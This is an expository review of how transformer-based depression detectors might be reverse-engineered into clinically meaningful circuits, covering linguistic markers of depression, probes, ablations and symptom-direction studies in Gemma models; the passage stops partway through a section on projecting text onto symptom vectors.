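# Finding clinically meaningful circuits in language models that detect depression

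## How language models detect depression, and what it means to find a circuit in one

Depression detection means estimating from a person's writing or speech whether they are depressed, how severely, or with which symptoms. Most recent detectors are transformers, the neural network design behind current language models. A transformer trained for this task outputs a score but no explanation of how it was computed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to find that explanation by reverse-engineering the network's internal computations. They often look for a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation. A circuit in a depression detector would be clinically meaningful if that part corresponded to something a clinician would recognise as a sign of depression, such as a report of lost sleep, and not to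 something like the name of the forum where a post appeared.

### What goes in and what comes out

Some of the text comes from clinical assessments. DAIC-WOZ, a widely used collection, contains interviews in which a human-operated virtual agent asks each participant a fixed set of questions. Other text is written outside assessments, such as Reddit posts, diary entries in an app or messages to a chatbot. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) reviews earlier work on both kinds, as well as on prescribers' notes about 48,594 patients, a less direct source because the words are the clinician's.

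The outputs vary too. Many detectors give only a yes or no. *AttentionDep* (Ibrahimov, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) sorts each post into one of four ordered levels (minimal, mild, moderate or severe). In *Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2023) trained models to decide whether a post bears on any of the 21 symptoms in the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II), a self-report questionnaire. The system in *The MADRS Pipeline* (2026) estimates a severity for each item of a scale that clinicians fill in during an interview, and its developers checked it against roughly 16,000 expert ratings. The choice of output probably affects what a model represents internally. A model that must score insomnia and guilt separately has to distinguish them somewhere, while training on a single yes-or-no label does not particularly encourage that distinction.

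The list of symptoms comes from the DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association:

1. depressed mood
2. loss of interest or pleasure (anhedonia)
3. change in appetite or weight
4. disturbed sleep
5. slowed or agitated movement (psychomotor change)
6. fatigue
7. feelings of worthlessness or guilt
8. difficulty concentrating
9. thoughts of death or suicide

A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of these over the same two weeks, including one of the first two, so two patients with the same diagnosis may share only one symptom. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* that 3,703 patients who met the criteria in one large treatment trial had 1,030 different symptom profiles.

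The PHQ-9 questionnaire scores the symptoms on this list. It has one question per symptom, and the respondent rates how often each has been a problem over the past two weeks, from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. Researchers who want a yes-or-no label often count a total of 10 or more as depression. The PHQ-8, which supplies the labels for DAIC-WOZ, leaves out the question on suicidal thoughts, so its maximum is 24. A detector trained on either one learns to predict a questionnaire total, which is a decent but imperfect proxy for a clinical interview.

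### One sentence through the network

Ibrahimov and colleagues contrast "I'm tired from a productive lecture" with "I'm so tired of living". A detector that counts gloomy words would treat "tired" the same way in both sentences. A transformer can distinguish them by using context, such as "of living" in the second.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special token in front to stand for the whole text. Each token gets a starting vector from a lookup table (768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT, a widely used transformer). At this point the vector for "tired" is the same in both sentences, position aside. A stack of layers then updates it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for token *i* at layer *l* as

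h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where *h* is the token's running vector, *a* is what the attention heads add and *f* is what the MLP adds. The sequence of running vectors is the residual stream.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each position, a head computes weights, which sum to one, over the positions it can draw on. It then adds the weighted average of transformed vectors from those positions. In a hypothetical example, one head might copy information about "living" into the position of "tired". The MLP, which processes each position separately, can then turn the combination into a meaning neither word carried alone, such as weariness with life. A circuit study would have to find which heads and MLPs do this in a given classifier.

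The classification head is a small final layer. In *Detecting mental disorder on social media* (2024), the base model is BERTweet, a relative of BERT, and the head uses the first token's final vector to compute one number, a logit, for each class. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If the logit for "depressed" exceeds the other class's logit by 2, the probability of depression is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 0.88.

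The residual stream is a running sum, so the gap between the two logits is also a sum, if we ignore the normalisation steps that rescale the vectors between layers. Each head and each MLP contributes a term, so a researcher can measure how much each one contributes to the 0.88. But a component can also affect the gap indirectly by changing what later components do, which its own term doesn't capture.

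BERTweet here is a fine-tuned encoder, a pre-trained network that its developers trained further on labelled posts. They went through the data eight times, in steps small enough to change the weights only slightly, and the resulting model does a single task. A prompted generative model is given an instruction instead, and its weights stay the same. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026) prompts a model to mark each of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms as present, absent or unclear, and to copy out a short span of the post as evidence for each symptom it marks present. *Navigating through the hidden embedding space* (Ravenda, Raballo and colleagues, 2025) has a model answer only 0 or 1 to whether a Reddit post helps to answer a given BDI-II item. Some models combine the two approaches, such as MentaLLaMA, a generative model fine-tuned on mental health data.

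The two designs require different circuit searches. A prompted model has no classification head, so the natural quantity to explain is the difference between the logits for "1" and "0" as the next token. Its attention heads also can't copy information from later positions, so the model can only combine "tired" with "living" at "living" or later, while BERT can combine them at either word. A circuit found in one design is therefore at most a hint about the circuit in the other.

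### What the usual explanations give a clinician

Developers of depression detectors already offer explanations, mostly of four kinds.

Attention weights are the easiest explanation to obtain, because the network already computes them. Ibrahimov and colleagues present theirs as showing which words the model treats as relevant to depression. A heavy weight on "worthless" tells a clinician that the vector at that position made up a large share of a weighted combination of vectors, but not what the vector contained or whether any later computation depended on it. In AttentionDep, each word's vector has already passed through a network that blends in the neighbouring words, so in "tired of living", a heavy weight on "tired" may be due in large part to "living".

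LIME and SHAP explain a model's predictions using only its inputs and outputs. To explain one prediction, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words missing, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple linear formula whose coefficients rank the words. In *Toward explainable AI (XAI) for mental health detection based on language behavior*, Kerz, Zanwar and colleagues (2023) used LIME and an attention-based method to find which categories of words transformer classifiers relied on to detect depression and four other conditions. SHAP measures how much adding a word changes the score, averaged over all the sets of other words it could join. Suppose a model gives 0.1 with neither "tired" nor "living" in the text, 0.3 with "tired" alone, 0.2 with "living" alone and 0.9 with both. SHAP credits "tired" with 0.45 and "living" with 0.35. These add up to the full increase of 0.8,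 but most of that increase came from the two words appearing together, and SHAP splits this joint effect between them.

Such word lists are useful because they can give a clinician good reason to distrust a score, for example when the top word is the name of an antidepressant. But LIME and SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they would give the same explanations for two networks that scored every possible text identically, even if one combined the two words step by step and the other had memorised the phrase.

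Written rationales are the most readable of the four. Bao and colleagues trained models to output a label followed by sentences from the post that support it, and evaluated the sentences partly by their overlap with spans that human annotators had marked. This overlap measures whether an explanation is sensible. In their two-step version, a BERT model classifies the post and a separate T5 model writes the explanation without access to the classifier's computation, so the explanation cannot be a report of that computation. The single-step version produces the label first, so the explanation did not lead to the label. When a model is asked to reason before it answers, the reasoning can affect the answer, but the written steps may still differ from the computation that determines it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes detecting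 this mismatch by comparing written reasoning with a graph of the internal computation behind it.

### Directions, features, probes, ablations and circuits

Researchers have to examine a network's internals, and at some point intervene on them, to identify which computation produced a score. Five terms recur in this work.

A *direction* is a vector in activation space along which a concept seems to vary. Zhu and colleagues computed a depression direction by averaging a model's activations over descriptions of depressive symptoms and subtracting the average over cheerful passages. A new text scores high if its average activation points the same way.

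A *feature* is a direction that responds to one recognisable kind of input. Researchers usually find features with an algorithm, such as a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) applied one to a classifier of suicidal ideation. Some of the 4,096 features it produced responded most strongly to posts about family problems.

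A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025) trained a small network to predict people's PHQ-9 scores from a language model's activations, taken just after their answers to open-ended questions. Probes can make a model appear to encode more than it does. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that many early probes, without proper controls, seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones.

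An *ablation* removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) set single attention heads to zero while a model wrote text expressing an emotion, and measured how far the activation fell along the direction for that emotion. If removing a component destroys a behaviour, the component was necessary for it, at least on the texts tested. Steering adds a direction to the activations, and if the behaviour appears, the direction was enough to produce it in that context. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets both methods this way, but warns that either can push a network into states it would never reach on real text.

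A *circuit* is a path of such pieces. In a textbook example retold by Rai and colleagues, a small model is given a passage that mentions "Mr Dursley" and later ends at "Mr D". The name is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". At "urs", one head has recorded that the preceding token was "D". At the final "D", a second head uses that record to find "urs" and raises its probability as the next token. These two heads and the connection between them form the circuit that continues a repeated name. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes searching for circuits as trying to identify the attention heads, MLPs or connections whose activity causally contributes to an output.

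Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish a narrow technical sense of "mechanistic", which requires a causal explanation, from a broad sense that covers any description of a model's internals. Several papers on depression and suicide risk are mechanistic only in the broad sense.

### A ladder of claims

Statements about what a depression model does inside come in four strengths, and each needs its own evidence.

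1. *The information is present.* A probe, direction or feature recovers the symptom from the activations of texts that played no part in building it.
2. *The model uses it.* Changing the information changes the score, and does so more than a random change of the same size.
3. *The route is known.* Researchers can name the components that extract the information, carry it and turn it into a score, and those components on their own reproduce most of the model's behaviour.
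4. *The route matches a clinical construct.* It responds to the symptom in whatever words a person reports it, stays quiet when only the topic or the forum is the same, and agrees with an independent clinical assessment.

A model's activations can contain much more information than its answers use. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a seven-billion-parameter model 400 patient cases, 144 of which involved hazards such as suicide risk. The model's answers caught 65 of the 144. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, meaning that a random hazardous case outranked a random harmless one 98% of the time. Some of that performance may reflect where the cases came from. Physicians wrote 132 of the hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a probe that only told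 the two sources apart would reach about 0.83. The intervention results are harder to explain this way. The researchers found 3,695 sparse features associated with hazard, but when they forced the top 20 to the levels typical of caught cases, the model still missed all 79 hazards it had originally missed. Adding a direction to the activations worked better, recovering 19 of the 79 at the highest strength.

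For depression, most of the evidence concerns whether relevant information is present in a model, not whether it affects the model's output. Zhu and colleagues recovered groups of symptoms from a general-purpose model, but they did not intervene on it, and the model was not classifying anything, so there was no score to explain. Ghanadian and colleagues studied a working classifier for suicidal ideation. They state that the separation they measured does not establish causal importance, and they leave interventions to future work.

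Ravenda and colleagues come closest to showing that a model uses an internal representation of symptoms. They added a vector at a model's middle layer, and its answers about symptoms and its completed BDI-II questionnaires became more accurate. But they built the vector by pairing posts with right and wrong answers and taking the difference between the average activations. The vector therefore separates correct from incorrect answers to a given item. Its effect shows that it can change the model's answers, but not that the model normally relies on a representation of a symptom such as sadness. A fair test would need controls such as matched texts with reversed labels, paraphrases, and random directions of equal size. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of a related problem, describes similar controls.

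Other recent experiments intervene on something different from detection. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, filtered and amplified the expression of depression in five models. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, removed a direction that makes models refuse to engage with people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Their experiment concerns how a model replies and doesn't establish how it recognises risk.

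As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have traced a complete, causally tested circuit in a depression classifier. There is even less evidence that a route within such a model matches a clinical construct. The symptom scores of Zhu and colleagues follow clinicians' annotations, in that passages about each group of symptoms scored highest on the matching axis, even in text not used to construct the axes. But Zhu and colleagues computed these scores from the model's activations, and no known route connects what the scores measure to the model's decision. The researchers also warn that agreement with annotators is not clinical validity.

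## The signs of depression in language that a circuit might carry

Psychologists have looked for signs of depression in people's word use since the 1970s, and the signs they found are plausible candidates for what a circuit in a depression detector might compute. These signs are called linguistic markers, which are measurable properties of language that become more or less frequent with depression. Most of the evidence comes from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that checks each word of a text against lists for categories such as negative emotion and outputs the percentage of words in each category.

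Most single markers are weak by either of the two main measures researchers use. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in depression scores that the marker accounts for. Cohen's d is the difference between the marker's average in depressed people and its average in healthy controls, in standard deviations.

### "I" and "we"

Depressed people use "I", "me" and "my" slightly more often than other people. The usual explanation is that someone who loses an important source of self-esteem, such as a partner, can get stuck in thinking about themselves. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) pooled 21 correlations, many of them unpublished, covering 3,758 people. The overall correlation was 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.16), and neither gender nor publication status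 affected it. The link is real but small, since a correlation of 0.13 means that these pronouns account for less than 2% of the variation in depression (0.13² ≈ 0.017).

Studies comparing diagnosed or high-scoring people with healthy controls find a somewhat larger effect, with d = 0.44 in *Linguistic features in depression* (Tølbøll, 2019). If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random depressed person uses more "I" words than a random control about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

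Detection is often harder than that, because the people being compared are all in some kind of distress. Efe, Baldofski and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service*, analysed 661,131 messages from 6,962 users of a German service for young people. About 70% of them had made contact because of psychiatric symptoms. "I" words correlated with depression at only 0.08, and slightly more with suicidality (0.11) and self-harm (0.10). "We" words had a stronger, negative correlation with depression (−0.14), perhaps because depressed people are more isolated. Counsellors noted depression from the chats instead of using a standard questionnaire, which may have weakened all these correlations.

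*A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* also found "we" to be a stronger marker than "I". Adults with symptoms completed several writing tasks, and the significant markers differed from task to task. In the pooled texts, "we" words correlated with PHQ-9 scores at −0.25, while "I" words were not among the significant markers.

Tackman, Sbarra and colleagues concluded in *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019) that "I" words are better seen as a sign of proneness to distress than of depression specifically. They pooled data from 4,754 people in six laboratories. The link between depression and "I" words shrank substantially when they controlled for negative emotionality, a general tendency to feel bad, but controlling for depression did not shrink the link between negative emotionality and "I" words in the same way.

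The link between "I" words and depressive symptoms also depends on the topic. Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, randomly assigned 457 students to write for three minutes about either the saddest or the happiest event they could recall. Use of "I" words correlated with depressive symptoms at 0.15 in the sad stories and at −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, in the happy ones. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, had 61 students describe both kinds of event. In the sad accounts, first-person pronouns made up 5.7% of the words used by students with symptoms and 4.1% of those used by the others. The happy accounts showed no clear difference, but the sample was too small to establish that the two contexts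 differ.

Counting "I" needs very little machinery. "I", "me" and "my" already have their own starting vectors. Suppose an attention head gives each of the *n* tokens in a text the same weight, 1/*n*, and copies a 1 from every first-person pronoun and a 0 from everything else. It then adds

(number of first-person pronouns) / *n*

to the residual stream, which is LIWC's measure up to a factor of 100. Researchers could probably find a circuit this simple quite easily, but it would also count the "I" in a quoted song lyric. The results on sad and happy memories suggest that a better signal would combine the pronoun with what the writer says about themselves, which takes at least one more step.

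### Emotion words

According to the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive theory, depressed people see themselves, the world and the future in a negative light, so they should use more negative and fewer positive emotion words. Tølbøll's pooled results fit this. Depressed people used more negative words than controls (d = 0.72) and fewer positive words (d = −0.38). Of the three markers she examined, negative words showed the largest difference between the groups but the weakest correlation with the severity of depression, at 0.12 compared with −0.21 for positive words.

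Results vary between studies. In *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis*, depressed patients from Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia used more negative and anxious words than healthy participants. In the German chats, negative emotion words correlated with depression at 0.12 but with anxiety at 0.15, and positive words had almost no relation to depression (0.01). The medium can also matter. In *Fabla*, a study of diary methods, negative emotion words correlated with depression at 0.29 when people spoke their entries, but not significantly when they typed them. The sample was small, and none of the 36 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

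Part of the problem may be the reliance on word counts. *Semantic Agency Patterns Signal Depressive Experiences* (Witkowska, Beneda et al., 2026) cites earlier work on Facebook in which the number of emotion words did not predict how people said they felt, while human readers' ratings of the same kind of posts did. If so, the posts contain usable information about mood that word counts largely miss, which is a fairly good reason to expect a capable language model to compute something richer than a count.

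A circuit that detects depression would at least have to handle negation. LIWC, a word-counting program, counts "happy" as a positive word even in "I'm not happy." A transformer could avoid this mistake if an attention head copied information about "not" to the position of "happy" and an MLP then reversed the sign of the emotion. The circuit would also need to tell a bad mood from a bad event, since someone describing a funeral uses sad words whether or not they are depressed.

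### Absolutist words

Cognitive therapists regard all-or-nothing thinking as one of the distortions that keep depression going. *In an Absolute State* (Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone, 2018) looked for it by counting 19 words, such as "always" and "totally", in posts by more than 6,400 members of 63 internet forums. These words made up 0.97% of the words in control forums, 1.45% in both anxiety and depression forums, and 1.80% in forums about suicidal thoughts.

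The reported effect size for depression forums against control forums is d = 3.14, which would be enormous. But the gap between them is 0.48 percentage points and the standard deviations are 0.85 and 1.0 points, which gives a d of about 0.5. The larger figure probably measures the gap against the variation between whole forums, which is much smaller than the variation between people. The smaller figure is more relevant for a detector that scores individuals. The marker also can't distinguish depression from anxiety, because the forums for the two conditions had the same average.

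Forums for people who felt they had recovered from depression also had elevated levels of absolutist words. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone think this suggests that absolutist thinking makes people vulnerable to depression and persists between episodes. That would be clinically interesting, but a detector that relies on these words might keep flagging people who are now well.

Counting absolutist words is a little harder than counting pronouns. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone had to subtract phrases such as "not completely", "almost completely" and "hello everyone", where the listed word isn't absolute. A transformer could do the same with a head that records the preceding token, as in the Dursley example, and an MLP that cancels "completely" after "almost". This small circuit is plausible, but nobody appears to have looked for it.

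### Rumination and loss of agency

Some signs of depression lie in how a person's thoughts unfold, and no word list captures them well. One is rumination, which is repetitive, self-focused negative thinking. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection* (Smrke, Mlakar and colleagues, 2021) and *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders* (Močnik, Rehberger and colleagues, 2025) both summarize earlier reviews and list ruminative language among the cues of depression, but neither gives a pooled effect size for it.

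Word counts offer only indirect evidence. In the trial with several writing tasks, words about thinking correlated with depressive symptoms at 0.24. In *Me, myself, and I*, people recalled negative memories. Among those who had never been depressed, use of "I" words correlated at 0.47 with brooding, the gloomy kind of rumination. Among patients with major depression, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. So "I" words may be a poor measure of brooding in the people clinicians are most concerned about, even if they reflect it in people who have never been depressed.

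To recognise rumination, a model would have to detect that a text keeps returning to the same negative thought about the writer. Attention heads that match repeated tokens could do this for exact repetition. But "I ruined it", "it was my fault" and "if I'd only called her" express much the same thought in different words, so the model would need to compare meanings across distant positions. Rumination also continues over days, and a detector that scores one post at a time would miss repetition across posts.

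There is better quantitative evidence for loss of agency, a weakened sense that one can act and achieve things. Witkowska and colleagues measured agency in 17,664 tweets and 3,033 Reddit posts about the period after childbirth. They used BERTAgent, a transformer fine-tuned on human ratings, which scores each sentence from −100 to 100. A sentence about "sinking deeper and deeper" scored about −47, and one about proudly running a first kilometre scored 56.

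Two psychologists then judged whether the writers of 2,000 tweets and 500 Reddit posts were currently going through depressive experiences. With "I" words and emotion words held constant, each one-point drop in agency raised the odds that they said yes by about 4% on Twitter and 7% on Reddit. A drop of one standard deviation nearly doubled the odds on both platforms, an effect comparable to that of "I" words in the same data. But none of the writers had a verified diagnosis, and the psychologists judged the same words that BERTAgent scored. The result therefore links low agency to text that experts read as depressed, which is weaker evidence than a link to depression itself.

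To measure agency, a model has to understand who is acting and whether they are succeeding. "Striving to achieve my goals" and "struggling to achieve my goals" differ by one verb but express different degrees of agency, and a car that "runs on gas" has less agency than a woman who "runs for office". BERTAgent is evidence that a fine-tuned transformer can approximate this understanding, so a depression classifier could conceivably contain a similar computation.

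### Mentions of symptoms

The most direct sign is a person describing a symptom. Examples in the reviews include "sleep", "tears", "alone", "hopeless" and "worthless", along with treatment words such as "therapy" and "side effects". *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* (Min, Yeum and colleagues, 2025) tested 105 language features from 304 recorded interviews with 92 Korean patients against a clinician-rated depression scale. Words about death had the strongest association with severity, though they made up only about 0.24% of what patients said.

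People often write about depression without reporting that they are depressed. Witkowska and colleagues sorted tweets into topics and measured how close each topic was to the word "depression". One of the two closest topics consisted largely of advocacy and information about mental health, and only a small portion of its tweets were about the writer's own experience. The psychologists' rules for coding posts therefore excluded past episodes, educational material from professionals, worries about future depression, and speculation about other people.

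The following invented sentences extend those rules to disturbed sleep.

| Sentence | Current symptom of the writer? | What a model has to track |
|---|---|---|
| I haven't slept properly for weeks. | Yes | That "haven't slept" means insomnia |
| My sister hasn't slept properly for weeks. | No | Whose sleep it is |
| I'm not having trouble sleeping any more. | No | Negation |
| I barely slept the winter after the divorce. | No | Time |
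| "I can't sleep," he said, so I made tea. | No | Quotation |
| If I stop sleeping again, I'll call the clinic. | No | That it hasn't happened |

A program that counted forms of "sleep" would treat all six alike. To get them right, a transformer has to recognise the symptom and bind it to the writer, representing "insomnia" and "the writer, now" as belonging together. Attention heads would have to move information about the subject, the tense and any negation to the position where the model represents the symptom, or move all of this and the symptom to a later position.

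The quotation is especially hard for a prompted generative model because "he said" comes after "sleep", so the model can't use it when processing "sleep". The model can attribute the insomnia to someone else only at a later position, so a circuit that links symptoms to people might have a separate step that corrects an earlier attribution.

Sentences that differ in only one of these respects help test whether a circuit does the binding, because a change in the score can be traced to that difference.

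### Other languages and other groups

Min and colleagues found no significant association between "I" words and severity in their Korean sample. They offer two explanations: the marker may have been less informative because all the patients already had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and Korean speakers often leave pronouns out when the subject is clear. Their method may also have contributed, because they translated the transcripts into English with software before counting. English sentences normally need a subject, so the software presumably added some of the "I"s. Pronoun dropping is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Chinese allows it too and Wang and colleagues still found a difference in sad memories.

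A larger problem is that language markers of depression can differ by race even within English. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, studied the Facebook posts of 868 Americans, with equal numbers of Black and White participants matched on age and gender. White participants with higher PHQ-9 scores used more "I" words. Black participants used more "I" words than White participants overall, but their use did not increase with their scores. Across the whole sample, 23 topics of negative emotion correlated with depression, but five of these, including self-criticism, worthlessness and despair, correlated with severity only among White participants.

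They then trained models on each group and tested them on both. One set of models used words, short phrases, LIWC categories and topics, and the other used activations from the last two layers of BERT. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores.

| Model input | Trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and topics | White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
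| Words and topics | Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT activations | White users | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT activations | Black users | 0.161 | 0.058 |

Training on Black users' posts did not help models detect depression in Black users, so the makeup of the training data doesn't fully explain the gap. Rai, Stade and colleagues suggest that depression may not show up in Black people's language, or may show up in markers they did not examine, such as tone of voice. In Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, lead author Sunny Rai added that models might need more data to learn the patterns, or that stigma might keep Black users from showing signs of depression on social media.

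In *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) objects to the first of these explanations. He argues that Facebook is public and that Black users who face racism as well as the stigma of mental illness have particular reason to keep such feelings for private settings. Posts also contain little context, and BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, while newer models were trained on far more varied text. He adds that Black Americans differ greatly among themselves.

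His point about the public setting seems the strongest, and testing it would require private messages or therapy transcripts. His point about BERT explains less, because the models built on words and topics had none of BERT's training and did about as badly on Black users. A newer model might still detect expressions that neither kind of input captures.

A circuit can therefore be more informative about depression in one group than in another. A circuit that raised the depression score with each "I" would carry some information about depression in this sample's White participants and almost none about depression in its Black participants. It would also tend to overstate Black participants' depression, because they used more "I" words overall.

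Among White users, models using words and topics did slightly better than those using BERT. A detector can therefore reach typical accuracy by combining many weak cues, without any internal mechanism that links a symptom to the writer. Researchers who examine the internals of an accurate classifier may find only many small contributions from individual words.

### A working test of "clinically meaningful"

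Given these findings, a signal inside a detector must meet three requirements to be called clinically meaningful. These requirements break down the last claim on the ladder, that a route matches a clinical construct.

1. It maps to a recognised symptom or psychological process, such as insomnia or rumination.
2. It belongs to the writer, so it stays low when the symptom is someone else's, in the past, denied or quoted.
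3. It varies with severity, as measured by an independent assessment.

A count of "I" words does poorly on this test. Self-focus is a recognised process, but the count seems to reflect general distress at least as much. It also fails to track severity among patients, where that would matter most. In *Me, myself, and I*, the correlation between patients' use of "I" words in negative memories and their depressive symptoms was −0.03. Severity varies less among patients than in the general population, which lowers any correlation, but probably not all the way to zero. Absolutist words correspond to a process that therapists recognise, and they were more common in forums about suicidal thoughts than in depression forums. However, they persist after recovery, which makes them a weaker measure of someone's current state.

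A signal may track differences in severity between people better than changes within one person over time, or the reverse. In Min and colleagues' study, changes in patients' use of death words between visits correlated with changes in severity at 0.35 among those who already had moderate to severe depression, and at 0.15 among those with milder symptoms. The marker may therefore be more useful for monitoring someone who is already very unwell than for catching a relapse early.

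A description of a symptom, correctly attributed to the writer, is the most promising candidate, and it also requires the most computation. Its signal could also increase with the symptom's frequency, which is how the PHQ-9 grades symptoms. For disturbed sleep, the signal should be stronger for "I've been awake most of the night all week" than for "I slept badly on Tuesday". A model that responded equally to both would have detected the topic of sleep, or at most a complaint, but not how bad the problem was.

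## Reading symptoms as directions in the residual stream

Zhu and colleagues have made the most direct attempt so far to read kinds of depressive symptoms from a language model's activations. They used Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers and a 5,376-dimensional residual stream. They chose the version that had only been pre-trained, because later safety training might distort how the model represents symptoms. They averaged the activations produced by descriptions of each kind of symptom, then compared the activations from new text with those averages.

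### From questionnaires to symptom vectors

The descriptions came from six clinical instruments: the DSM-5, its international counterpart the ICD-10, the PHQ-9, two scales that clinicians fill in (HAM-D and MADRS), and PROCEED, a list of outcomes that matter to patients. Zhu and colleagues cut these into 51 excerpts. One psychiatrist sorted the excerpts into three groups, and a second reviewed every assignment.

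- *Mood* (19 excerpts) covers low mood, loss of interest, guilt and poor concentration.
- *Somatic* (24 excerpts) covers appetite, sleep, movement and fatigue.
- *Suicidality* (8 excerpts) covers everything from passive death wishes to specific plans.

Merging nine symptoms into three groups left more excerpts in each group, but it means no vector represents insomnia or guilt alone.

The researchers ran each excerpt through the model and recorded the residual stream at the input and after every layer. They discarded the special token at the start of each text, whose activations can be enormous. The symptom vector for a group is the average of the remaining activations from its excerpts, which gives the typical position in activation space of text about those symptoms.

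The test set contained 423 other passages, 141 per group. These came from William Styron's memoir *Darkness Visible*, the clinical textbook *Handbook of Depression*, and Reddit posts that a psychologist had labelled by symptom.

### Choosing a layer

The averages differ from layer to layer, so Zhu and colleagues had to pick one. They used PERMANOVA, a test of whether groups differ that needs only the distance between each pair of items. Its statistic is

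pseudo-F = [B / (g − 1)] / [W / (n − g)]

where *B* is the variation between groups, *W* is the variation within them, *g* is the number of groups (3) and *n* the number of excerpts (51). Shuffling the group labels thousands of times shows how often chance alone produces a value as large. A group can also stand out merely because its members are more scattered, so the researchers excluded layers where a second test, PERMDISP, found significantly unequal scatter.

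They tried eight ways of measuring distance. The highest eligible pseudo-F, 6.91, came at layer 21 with the straight-line distance between excerpt averages. At that value, the groups account for about 22% of the variation among the excerpts. Two other measures peaked at layer 21, and the remaining five peaked between layers 35 and 40.

The symptom groups probably do separate in this model, but the choice of layer 21 is less well supported. The three measures that favor this layer are all based on straight-line distances between activations, so they are not independent confirmations. The excerpts aren't independent of each other either. For example, the DSM-5 and ICD-10 passages both mention "excessive or inappropriate guilt". The same excerpts were also used both to select the layer and to define the vectors.

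The same laboratory's earlier *Selected Mechanistic Interpretability Tools Showcase* (Precision Neurotherapeutics Lab) found the separation much deeper in the network of a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. Descriptions from the same symptom category clustered most clearly in layers 19 to 24 of 26, whereas layer 21 of Gemma-3-27B is only about a third of the way through. In some Gemma-2-2B layers, distances within categories were half those between categories.

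Length and layout, rather than symptoms, might explain much of the contrast between the closest and furthest pairs of descriptions in the showcase. The two furthest apart were the PHQ-9's somatic symptoms, a list of more than 100 words with a label for each symptom, and its suicidality symptoms, a single sentence of 14 words. The closest two, the somatic symptoms from HAM-D and PROCEED, are both long and divided under headings.

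In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained probes to distinguish self-harm posts from other posts in four small models. The probes did best at or near the final layer, even later than the best layers Zhu and colleagues found. They used only the last token of each post, whereas Zhu and colleagues averaged over all tokens, which may account for some of the difference. The self-harm direction also rotates across layers. Directions from neighbouring layers had cosine similarities of 0.76 to 0.92 on average, while those from the first and last thirds of the network had only 0.14 to 0.38. A researcher therefore can't assume that a symptom vector from one layer means the same thing 15 layers later.

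### The projection

Comparing a new passage with the three symptom vectors is hard because the vectors are nearly parallel, since activations from all kinds of text share a large common component. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that the average vectors for different word types in Gemma-2 clustered well away from zero. In the deeper layers, the distance from a typical word type's vector to the centre of the cluster was only 0.6 to 0.7 times the distance from the centre to zero. Averages over whole passages should vary even less.

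Zhu and colleagues deal with the overlap by computing three coefficients jointly:

β = G⁺Vc

Here *c* is the passage's average activation at layer 21, *V* is a matrix with the three symptom vectors as its rows, and *G* = *VV*ᵀ contains their pairwise dot products. *G*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *G*, a generalisation of the inverse that exists even when *G* has no inverse. β contains the weights that bring the weighted sum of the three vectors as close as possible to *c*.

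In a two-dimensional toy example, v₁ = (10, 1) represents mood and v₂ = (10, 2) represents suicidality. All text shares the first component, 10, and only the second distinguishes the symptoms. A text at c = (10, 1.5) has plain dot products of 101.5 with v₁ and 103 with v₂, which are close because the shared component contributes 100 to each. The joint calculation gives coefficients of (0.5, 0.5), since 0.5v₁ + 0.5v₂ = (10, 1.5).

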